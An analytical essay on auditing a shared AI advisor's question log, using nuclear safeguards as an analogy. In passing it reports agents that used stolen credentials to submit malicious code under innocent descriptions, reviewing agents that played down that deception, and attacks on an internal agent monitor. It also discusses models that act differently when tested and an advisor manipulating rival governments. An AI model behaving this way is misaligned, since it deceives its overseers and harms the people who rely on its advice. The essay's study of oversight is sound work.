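The last column is the most worrying, because one answer may be enough to plan an attack, and a small sample will almost certainly miss it. Sampling works well only against a member that breaks the rule habitually. A nuclear inspectorate has an easier job here, because a state needs kilograms of plutonium for a bomb and may have to take them from several containers.

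The auditors should also be unable to choose whose questions they read. If they pick the sample themselves, a member may suspect them of reading its questions more thoroughly than its rival's. They could instead select it with a public random number, such as a national lottery result, drawn after the operator has published the fingerprint. By then it is too late for the operator to remove an awkward entry, and anybody can confirm that the auditors followed the draw.

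### Letting a machine read everything

A second AI system, controlled by the auditors, could read all 10,000 conversations overnight. Then *n*/*N* equals 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴷ, and the result is limited only by how reliably the system recognises forbidden questions. A system that reads everything but recognises only one forbidden question in twenty has about a 64% chance of catching at least one. People who read 500 conversations and recognise every forbidden question in them have about the same chance.

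An auditor may fail to recognise plans for an invasion in the log because a careful government would spread them across questions that each seem innocent. Different ministries might ask, on different days, about tides in March, the weight a certain bridge can bear and the diesel consumption of heavy lorries. The auditor has to consider a member's questions together, and even then the pattern may fit a flood relief plan.

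The formula also assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic. If one member disguises all 20 forbidden questions in the same way, a reader that misses one will probably miss them all. In the extreme case, a reader with a 50% recognition rate has a 50% chance of catching all 20 and a 50% chance of catching none.

False alarms are easier to manage. Suppose the machine flags 90% of forbidden questions and 1% of innocent ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 forbidden questions and about 100 innocent ones. People can read 118 conversations much more carefully than 1,400, although about 85% of the 118 will be harmless. Those harmless conversations still contain governments' secrets, but the auditors never have to open the other 9,882.

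The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of machine reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read, so they delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description.

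The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. The inspecting body should therefore not use the shared advisor to audit the advisor's own log. Two readers from different developers would be better.

An automated reader can also have weaknesses that its owner does not know about. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

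Auditors can measure how often the machine recognises forbidden questions by planting some of their own in the copy of the log that it reads. If it flags 80 out of 100, the recognition rate for questions of that kind is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. IAEA inspectors do something similar when they give a plant's laboratory a standard sample to analyse. But auditors can only plant disguises they think of, so the measured rate will probably be too high for a government that has its intelligence service word its questions. Reading a random sample of the log by hand would reveal some of the disguises that the auditors had not thought of.

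### Questions that never reach the log

The fingerprint shows whether somebody has altered the log, but it cannot reveal a question put to an unlogged copy of the advisor. A member's receipt doesn't help either, because a member that wanted to keep its question out of the log won't complain when the entry is missing.

If an unlogged copy of the advisor ran on the operator's own computers, auditors could look for it by comparing the machines' total output with the log. AI output is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average answer has 2,000 tokens, 10,000 answers make 20 million. An estimate from electricity use that was accurate to 1% could be off by 200,000 tokens, or 100 answers, so it would not reveal 20 secret ones. A tamper-resistant counter on the machines would do much better because it counts tokens exactly. The method works like nuclear material accounting,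 except that auditors cannot recount the answers later if the counter fails.

Wijk and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, so the investigators had a second record to compare with the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

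The check was valuable because OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gap, and OpenAI later supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first. But a sample of 100 reliably finds only large gaps. If 20 out of 10,000 conversations were missing from the advisor's log, a check of this size would find at least one of them only about 18% of the time.

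A copy outside the operator's building would be harder to find. Running a model for a few hundred questions takes far fewer chips than training it, and those chips would not stand out in an ordinary data centre. Satellites can sometimes spot a secret enrichment plant but would be little use for finding a copied model, so the members would have to stop the copy from getting out.

A limit on outgoing data would help prevent theft of the model. If the model takes up two terabytes and the building's only connection carries at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to send it out. Members would still get their answers without delay, since ten thousand answers of 2,000 tokens take up roughly 80 megabytes. Guards would have to watch for people carrying storage devices, and the members could require several of them to approve any access to the model's files. No such measure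 applies to an AI system that a member built itself. A government with a good model of its own would have little reason to put its worst questions to the shared one.

### What AI auditors do today

Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies' private records, but so far the companies have mostly decided the terms. When METR and Redwood sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let them answer seven questions. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its own investigation was any good. The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. The team took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

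OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. That statement is a good model for an auditor of secret records, because readers can judge how much the gaps matter without seeing what was removed.

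The investigators also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The founding agreement for a shared advisor should give auditors a right of access, so that they do not depend on an invitation.

An earlier METR review gives the clearest evidence that outsiders can criticise secret material without disclosing it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models. By its own account, METR received a version with five of the redacted passages restored, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) stated publicly that the section on automated research did not "adequately support its conclusion", although readers could not see everything METR had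 seen.

### Auditors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. At the end of the month, the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

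Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. The governing board of a shared advisor could copy this rule almost word for word.

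Customer data stays off limits, however, even to METR. In another pilot, outside researchers studied conversations with Anthropic's models but never had access to the raw text, which stayed on the company's servers, where all the computation ran (Anthropic). These restrictions protect privacy, but they also mean that we can learn little from AI companies' experience about the hardest part of an auditor-only log, which is that auditors would have to read what the advisor's government customers asked it.

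Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Bank examiners are a better precedent for the log than for METR's work, because they can look at customers' loans and accounts.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside organisations, and linked these agreements to the White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of the organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not because a finding is unfavourable.

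Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation before publishing anything it learns from employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms and argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. It welcomes the work itself but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The auditors of a shared advisor, by contrast, would only check compliance with a rule.

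Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the published terms support the criticism. Similarly, if a government could choose which of its questions the auditors read, the log would do little to reassure the other members.

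An auditor's financial ties to the operator are a further problem. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The members of a shared advisor could avoid such ties by funding the inspecting body through fixed contributions, as the IAEA's members do, and banning it from selling anything to the operator.

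### Audits required by law

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law that applies to developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2028, these developers must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab. As with the log, an outsider reads private records and the public receives a summary. But each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

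Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the authorities that apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, and to ask only for data that they strictly need. When police, immigration or asylum authorities have developed certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them.

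This is close to the IAEA's rule for sensitive plant designs, and a government might accept it for some of its questions to a shared advisor. It would not cover the most sensitive questions, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

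## Which purposes of publishing every answer could such a log serve?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that only answers questions an oracle. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading guide to his book on advanced AI, summarises his warning that people might misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended. Whoever controlled it could gain enormous power over everyone else. The rules on who may ask questions and who receives the answers therefore matter a great deal.

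Supporters of publishing every answer could have at least six purposes in mind. They may want to catch forbidden questions, deny any member a private advantage, reassure rivals, let outsiders find wrong or manipulative answers, share the benefits, or hold governments accountable to the public. An auditor-only log would serve some of these purposes much better than others.

### A vaccine, a missile and some fish

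Suppose one of the ten members wants from the advisor a vaccine against a new strain of flu, a way to make its missiles more accurate, and a strategy for talks with a neighbour, also a member, about how to divide 100,000 tonnes of fish a year.

| Question | Publication to all members | Publication to everyone | Auditor-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | All ten can make the vaccine | Any country or company can make it | Only the asking member has it, unless it chooses to share |
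| Missile guidance | All ten can improve their missiles | Other governments and armed groups can too | Only the asking member has it, and auditors report a breach if the rule bans weapons work |
| Negotiating strategy | The neighbour reads it before the talks | The neighbour reads it, and so do both countries' fishermen | The asking member uses it in secret, and auditors find no breach |

Publishing the answers makes sense for the vaccine but is a terrible idea for the missile. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers a related choice, whether AI developers should publish their code and research. He expects more openness to do good in the short term, except for the code of autonomous weapons, which he has heard nobody propose releasing.

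The fishing talks are the hardest case. Governments regularly negotiate with their neighbours and take advice on how to do it, so the members would probably not forbid the question. But the answer could still leave the neighbour with far fewer fish.

### Catching forbidden questions

An auditor-only log serves this purpose fairly well, because auditors can have a machine read every conversation and then examine the suspicious ones themselves. Publication has the advantage of more readers. Suppose a government has disguised a forbidden question so well that any one reader has only a 30% chance of recognising it. If nine other governments read it and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 96%. The true figure would be lower, because readers would often make the same mistakes.

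The intended victim is also better than any auditor at recognizing a threat in the advisor's answers. A government planning an invasion might ask how much weight a certain bridge can bear. That question would mean little to an auditor, but it would alarm the country that owns the bridge.

The members could reduce this disadvantage by giving the auditors confidential lists of what they most want to protect, such as bridges, electricity substations and border crossings. The auditors' machine would search other members' questions for these. A list would leave out any weakness that the member had not noticed. It would also be very useful to an attacker if it leaked, but the log will contain equally dangerous information, so the auditors can store the lists with it.

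Publication would probably deter forbidden questions more strongly than an auditor-only log, because few governments would ask how to attack a neighbour if they knew the neighbour would read the question. It would also deter many legitimate questions. A government that wanted to repair the weak points of its power grid would have to tell nine other governments, or the whole world, where they were. With an auditor-only log, only the auditors could read the question, so the government could still ask it.

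### Private advantage

Suppose the two neighbours would have divided the fish equally without any advice, with 50,000 tonnes a year each. The advisor works out that the neighbour's government badly needs an agreement before an election, so the member that asked for advice holds out and gets 58,000 tonnes. The neighbour loses 8,000 tonnes a year and never learns why. An auditor may have read the whole plan before the talks began, but he found no breach and was not allowed to warn anyone.

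A defender of the log could reply that the neighbour was free to consult the advisor too. Equal access would help, but the neighbour has to realise in time that it needs advice, and a country with experienced negotiators may ask better questions. Nine other members might also ask about a small country that has only enough diplomats to ask about one or two of them.

Publication would make the fishing strategy almost worthless, because the strategy depends on the neighbour not knowing it. For other answers, publication would remove less of the advantage than it seems to. Bostrom notes that the originator of an idea can profit from it even when everybody is free to copy it, because copying takes time and the originator may own something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that develops a technique for reaching ore it already owns. Similarly, a published improvement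 in missile guidance would most help the members with the most missiles, and a country with a factory ready to make a published vaccine would bring it to market first.

If the members forbade advice on negotiating with one another, they would remove much of what a foreign ministry would want from the advisor, because they negotiate about trade, borders, rivers and debts. A ministry could also get around the ban by leaving out the names and asking about "a coastal state facing an election", and the auditors would have to guess which state it meant.

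A better remedy would be for the auditors to tell the neighbour that somebody had sought advice on the fishing talks, without revealing the advice. The neighbour could then also use the advisor to prepare. This would reduce the other side's advantage, but the neighbour would still not know which weakness the other side had found. More thorough auditing would not help, since the asking member has broken no rule.

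### Reassuring rivals

Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when a rival builds it first. Similarly, a member that receives every answer has less reason to build a competing advisor. An auditor-only log would assure the member that its rivals were following the rule, but the member still wouldn't know whether they were gaining more from the advisor than it was.

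A promise to publish is reassuring only if the members keep it. Bostrom writes that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share AI's benefits. He mentioned OpenAI as a company that had built openness into its brand. Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that open approaches seemed to be gaining ground as recently as 2017. OpenAI now controls how much outside investigators may print about its systems. The members of a shared advisor could stop publishing its answers as easily as they could abandon an auditor-only log, but the public would keep the answers already released.

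Publication could also frighten rivals. A government may have a good defensive reason to ask how a neighbour would invade, but if the answer were published, the neighbour would read a detailed study of its own army's weaknesses, written for a foreign general staff. With the log, only the auditors see the study, and they can ask what it was for.

However, auditors can reassure only governments that trust them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that secrecy can undermine the trust that countries need to cooperate. Another, by Boudreaux and colleagues, examines the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

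An inspecting body staffed mainly by citizens of the country that built the advisor would arouse the same suspicion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a similar concern about verification equipment built into AI hardware, which poorer countries might be able to use but not govern. All members should therefore have a say in appointing the auditors, including those that could not have built the advisor themselves.

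### Wrong and manipulative answers

Bostrom thinks people deceive themselves more easily about an AI system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less feedback about safety. He thinks outsiders, who are less invested in a project, may correct its mistakes. Similarly, a government pleased with the advisor's answer might need a check from someone less attached to that answer.

If everyone can read the vaccine design, thousands of virologists can look for mistakes in it. The auditors cannot match this, but they could send the design to two independent laboratories without saying who had asked for it. The member would also test the vaccine before using it, as it would a missile. It cannot test the fishing strategy in the same way, because if the talks go badly, nobody can repeat them with different advice to find out whether the advisor was at fault.

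Deliberate manipulation is harder to find than an honest mistake. Even an AI that only answers questions could have a reason to manipulate people. *Superintelligence 15* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that such a system still needs goals to decide how to think and which answers to produce. Bostrom has suggested putting each question to several differently built systems and accepting only answers they agree on. He has also suggested checking a random sample of answers, but he warns that a deceptive system might tell the truth only when it expected that someone could check.

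Unlike the members, the auditors could read the advice given to both sides. Suppose both neighbours ask about the fishing talks, and the advisor assures each that the other is bluffing. Either answer might look sensible on its own. A commenter on the guide worried that an AI controlled jointly by competitors could "divide and conquer" them. Auditors who compared the two answers might notice the advisor doing this, but they would need permission to report faults in the advisor as well as breaches by members.

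Rost (2026), who compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that disclosure is enough for the most capable systems. The simplest system he considers is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It does about as well as untrained volunteers, and its workings are secret for commercial reasons, so a court could restore oversight by forcing the company to disclose them. But the most advanced models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and full access to their internal workings doesn't solve this.

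If Rost is right, publishing the advisor's answers will become less useful as the advisor gets better. He admits that his six cases cannot show whether clever systems or weak institutions are to blame. His argument also applies to auditors, who would find an answer at least as hard to understand as the public would. So publishing to everyone is still the better way to find errors, especially in answers that specialists can test.

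### Sharing the benefits

An auditor-only log would not help share a vaccine. It would also put the auditors in an intolerable position during an epidemic, because they would know how to make the vaccine but have a duty not to tell anyone.

The members could solve this with a separate duty to share answers in listed fields, such as medicine, crop disease and earthquake prediction. The auditors would find such answers in the log and check that the member had shared them. The nuclear treaty similarly makes access to peaceful nuclear technology conditional on safeguards, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Klein and Patrick's study of this arrangement as a model for AI.

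No list will include everything useful. A cheaper way to make fertiliser might feed millions of people but also make one country's chemical industry very rich, and that country would argue that the method was a commercial secret. Publishing every answer would avoid this argument.

Compulsory sharing may also discourage people from using the answers. Bostrom discusses an old economic argument that companies need some monopoly profit to recover the cost of innovation. The advisor's answer might cost a few dollars, but trials of the vaccine would cost far more, and a company might not pay for them if its competitors could sell the same product. Bostrom finds the overall effect of openness on innovation unclear. The members could let the company that pays for the trials charge for the vaccine for some years, as a patent would, and let every member buy it at the same price.

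They could also share the profits instead of the answers. *open global investment comparisons and critique* describes Bostrom's 2025 proposal to open AI companies to investment from foreign governments and individuals around the world. If each member owned part of whatever companies made with the advisor's help, it would gain from its rivals' questions without reading them. But the dividend would arrive long after the member needed the vaccine, and a negotiating strategy earns no profit to share.

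### Public accountability

Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe what the accountable party does, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. An auditor-only log could meet all three between governments, because the auditors would see the questions, the member would explain itself, and the governing board would act on any breach.

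Citizens get much less from an auditor-only log. Suppose a government asks the advisor how to redraw its election districts so that it can never lose. The government has harmed no other member and broken no rule, so the auditors say nothing. Publishing the answer to all the members would inform nine foreign governments, but the voters would learn of the plan only if it were published to everyone.

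People disagree about whether a wide audience is an advantage. Bostrom describes technocrats who fear that public debate about advanced AI would produce "more heat than light", and their opponents, who think the subject is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Governments already take a lot of secret advice from lawyers, generals and diplomats, and some parliaments have committees that are allowed to see it.

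Each member's parliament could similarly appoint somebody to read its own government's part of the log. The auditors would confirm that this part was complete, and the other nine governments would learn nothing from the reading. This would work well in a country with an independent parliament, but a government that controlled its parliament would appoint a loyalist, so its citizens, who most need the arrangement, would benefit least from it.

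### Criticisms of the nuclear comparison

Many writers think that nuclear safeguards are a poor model for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it needs no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The article recommends building on organisations that set standards and manage risks for a particular industry, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

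These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could stop countries from building AI, but they matter less for a log of one system that its members have agreed to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers another common criticism, that software is intangible, by pointing to the expensive equipment and energy that developers need to build advanced AI. This is a good reply for an agency that inspects data centres, but it does not help auditors of a log, because they examine the advisor's output, which is intangible.

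Hatz defends the comparison differently. She finds that researchers often use nuclear history to describe a problem clearly, learn what will not work, or get a hearing for ambitious ideas, none of which requires the two technologies to be very similar. But an auditor-only log would copy the Agency's method, so differences that affect the method still count against it.

### Judgement instead of measurement

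The Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, but nobody can define a comparable threshold for harmful advice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. The answer to a question about airflow over a wing, for example, may help an airline or a missile designer.

Two honest auditors will therefore disagree. Suppose each separately reads the same 200 conversations and flags ten, with only five flagged by both. Their overall agreement is high, at 190 of the 200 conversations (95%), but they agree on only five of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. A member accused on this evidence could reasonably complain that another auditor would have cleared it.

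The inspecting body can reduce such disagreements by having two auditors judge every suspicious conversation independently, and it should publish how often they agree. The rule's decided examples would also help. Courts apply imprecise words such as "reasonable" by following earlier cases, and people accept most of their decisions. The Agency also has to make judgements, such as whether its staff have looked hard enough for a secret enrichment plant that may not exist. Auditors would rely on judgement more, because they would have to judge every suspicious conversation, while a nuclear inspector can often settle a question by weighing material.

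### Evidence from outside the log

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Satellites would also be little help in finding a secret copy of the advisor.

People's actions may still reveal the advice they received. If smugglers adopt a new way of disguising oil shipments, customs officers can describe it to the auditors, who can search the log for it. The auditors need not depend on warning signs in the log, just as the Agency does not depend only on what a state declares. A whistleblower in a ministry could also tell them about a question put to the advisor, which they could look for in the log.

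This works best for advice that leads to some unusual event. It would not work for the fishing talks, because countries also make bad bargains without an advisor, so the neighbour would have nothing suspicious to show the auditors.

### When the record is the valuable thing

An auditor who reads the missile answer learns the improvement and could take that knowledge home, whereas an inspector who reads a plutonium account does not acquire any plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar point about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with access to the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Leaked knowledge of how to aim a missile also can't be taken back, while a state whose rivals learn where its uranium is can at least move it.

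The nuclear field has had secrets of this kind too. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. This is why operators keep inspectors away from the inner workings of centrifuges. Auditors of an AI log would be in a worse position than those inspectors, because they often could not tell whether an answer was harmful without reading the valuable part.

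Even a very trustworthy staff would probably leak something eventually. Suppose 50 auditors work for 20 years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime military programme that built the first atomic bombs. The project controlled its staff far more strictly than an international inspecting body would.

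Narrow clearances would limit the damage from leaks. If only five auditors may open answers about missiles, the chance that one leaks over 20 years falls to about 10%, and an auditor who works on embargoes has no missile secrets to sell. The inspecting body could also choose the five from countries without missile programmes. But a government could then spread one plan across subjects that different auditors read, and no auditor would see enough of it to become suspicious.

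An automated auditor could compare everything in the log without showing most of the answers to anyone. For example, it could flag nine questions from three ministries that seemed related and show a human auditor the passages that suggested the link. However, anyone who stole or altered this machine could learn everything in the log or hide whatever they liked, so the members would need to guard it as carefully as the advisor itself.

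These risks are a better argument for keeping answers secret from everyone than for publishing them. An auditor might eventually leak the missile improvement, but under full publication the operator would give it to every member immediately.

### Publication with exceptions

Openness comes in degrees, as Bostrom observes, and a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The members could combine both approaches by publishing every answer by default but letting a member apply to keep a particular conversation in a log that only auditors may read.

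A panel of three auditors would be better placed than the asking member or the governing board to decide whether an answer stays secret. The asking member would keep every valuable answer to itself. If the board decided, ten governments would have to hear the secret to vote on it, and they might trade approvals with one another. The inspecting body could choose the auditors by lot, excluding citizens of the asking member and of any country the question concerned. The panel should decide before the advisor answers, because a member that had already read a brilliant answer would find a reason to keep it to itself.

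The rule needs a short list of grounds for exceptions. The negotiators of managed access left out "national security" because it could cover almost anything, and the members should leave it out too. They could allow exceptions for weak points in infrastructure, personal medical records and trade secrets that a member already had when it asked.

These grounds protect the information a member gives the advisor, not any advantage it gains from the answer. A government could safely describe the faults in its power grid, and learning how to repair them would give it no advantage over its neighbours. But if the panel granted an exception for the missile because the answer was too dangerous to publish, only the member that asked would have the better missile. For such questions, the panel needs the power to stop the advisor from answering at all.

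The exceptions could easily become the norm. Suppose the members ask 10,000 questions a year and request secrecy for 6,000 of them. A panel that works 250 days a year would have to decide 24 requests a day, or one every 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. If it approved 90%, more than half of all conversations would stay secret. The panel would have reason to be generous, because a member would complain loudly about a refusal, while nobody outside the inspecting body would see a wrongful approval. The public would meanwhile read thousands of harmless answers and might conclude that governments used the advisor only for harmless things.

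A limit of 100 exceptions a year for each member would keep the total to 1,000, or 10% of the questions, and leave the panel two hours for each. The limit would also have to cover length, or a ministry could put a year's secrets into one very long question. Each exception could also expire after ten years unless a new panel renewed it, so the public could eventually judge whether the first panel had been too lenient.

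The limit and the grounds must also be hard to change. If a simple majority of the board could relax them, members would expect secrecy to return as soon as the advisor produced something really valuable, which is the weakness Bostrom saw in reversible openness. Requiring all ten members to agree to any change would make this less likely.

Under this rule, the asking member would have to publish the vaccine and could not get help with the missile. It would also have no grounds for keeping its fishing strategy secret. It would probably prepare for the talks without the advisor, and the neighbour would keep its 50,000 tonnes.
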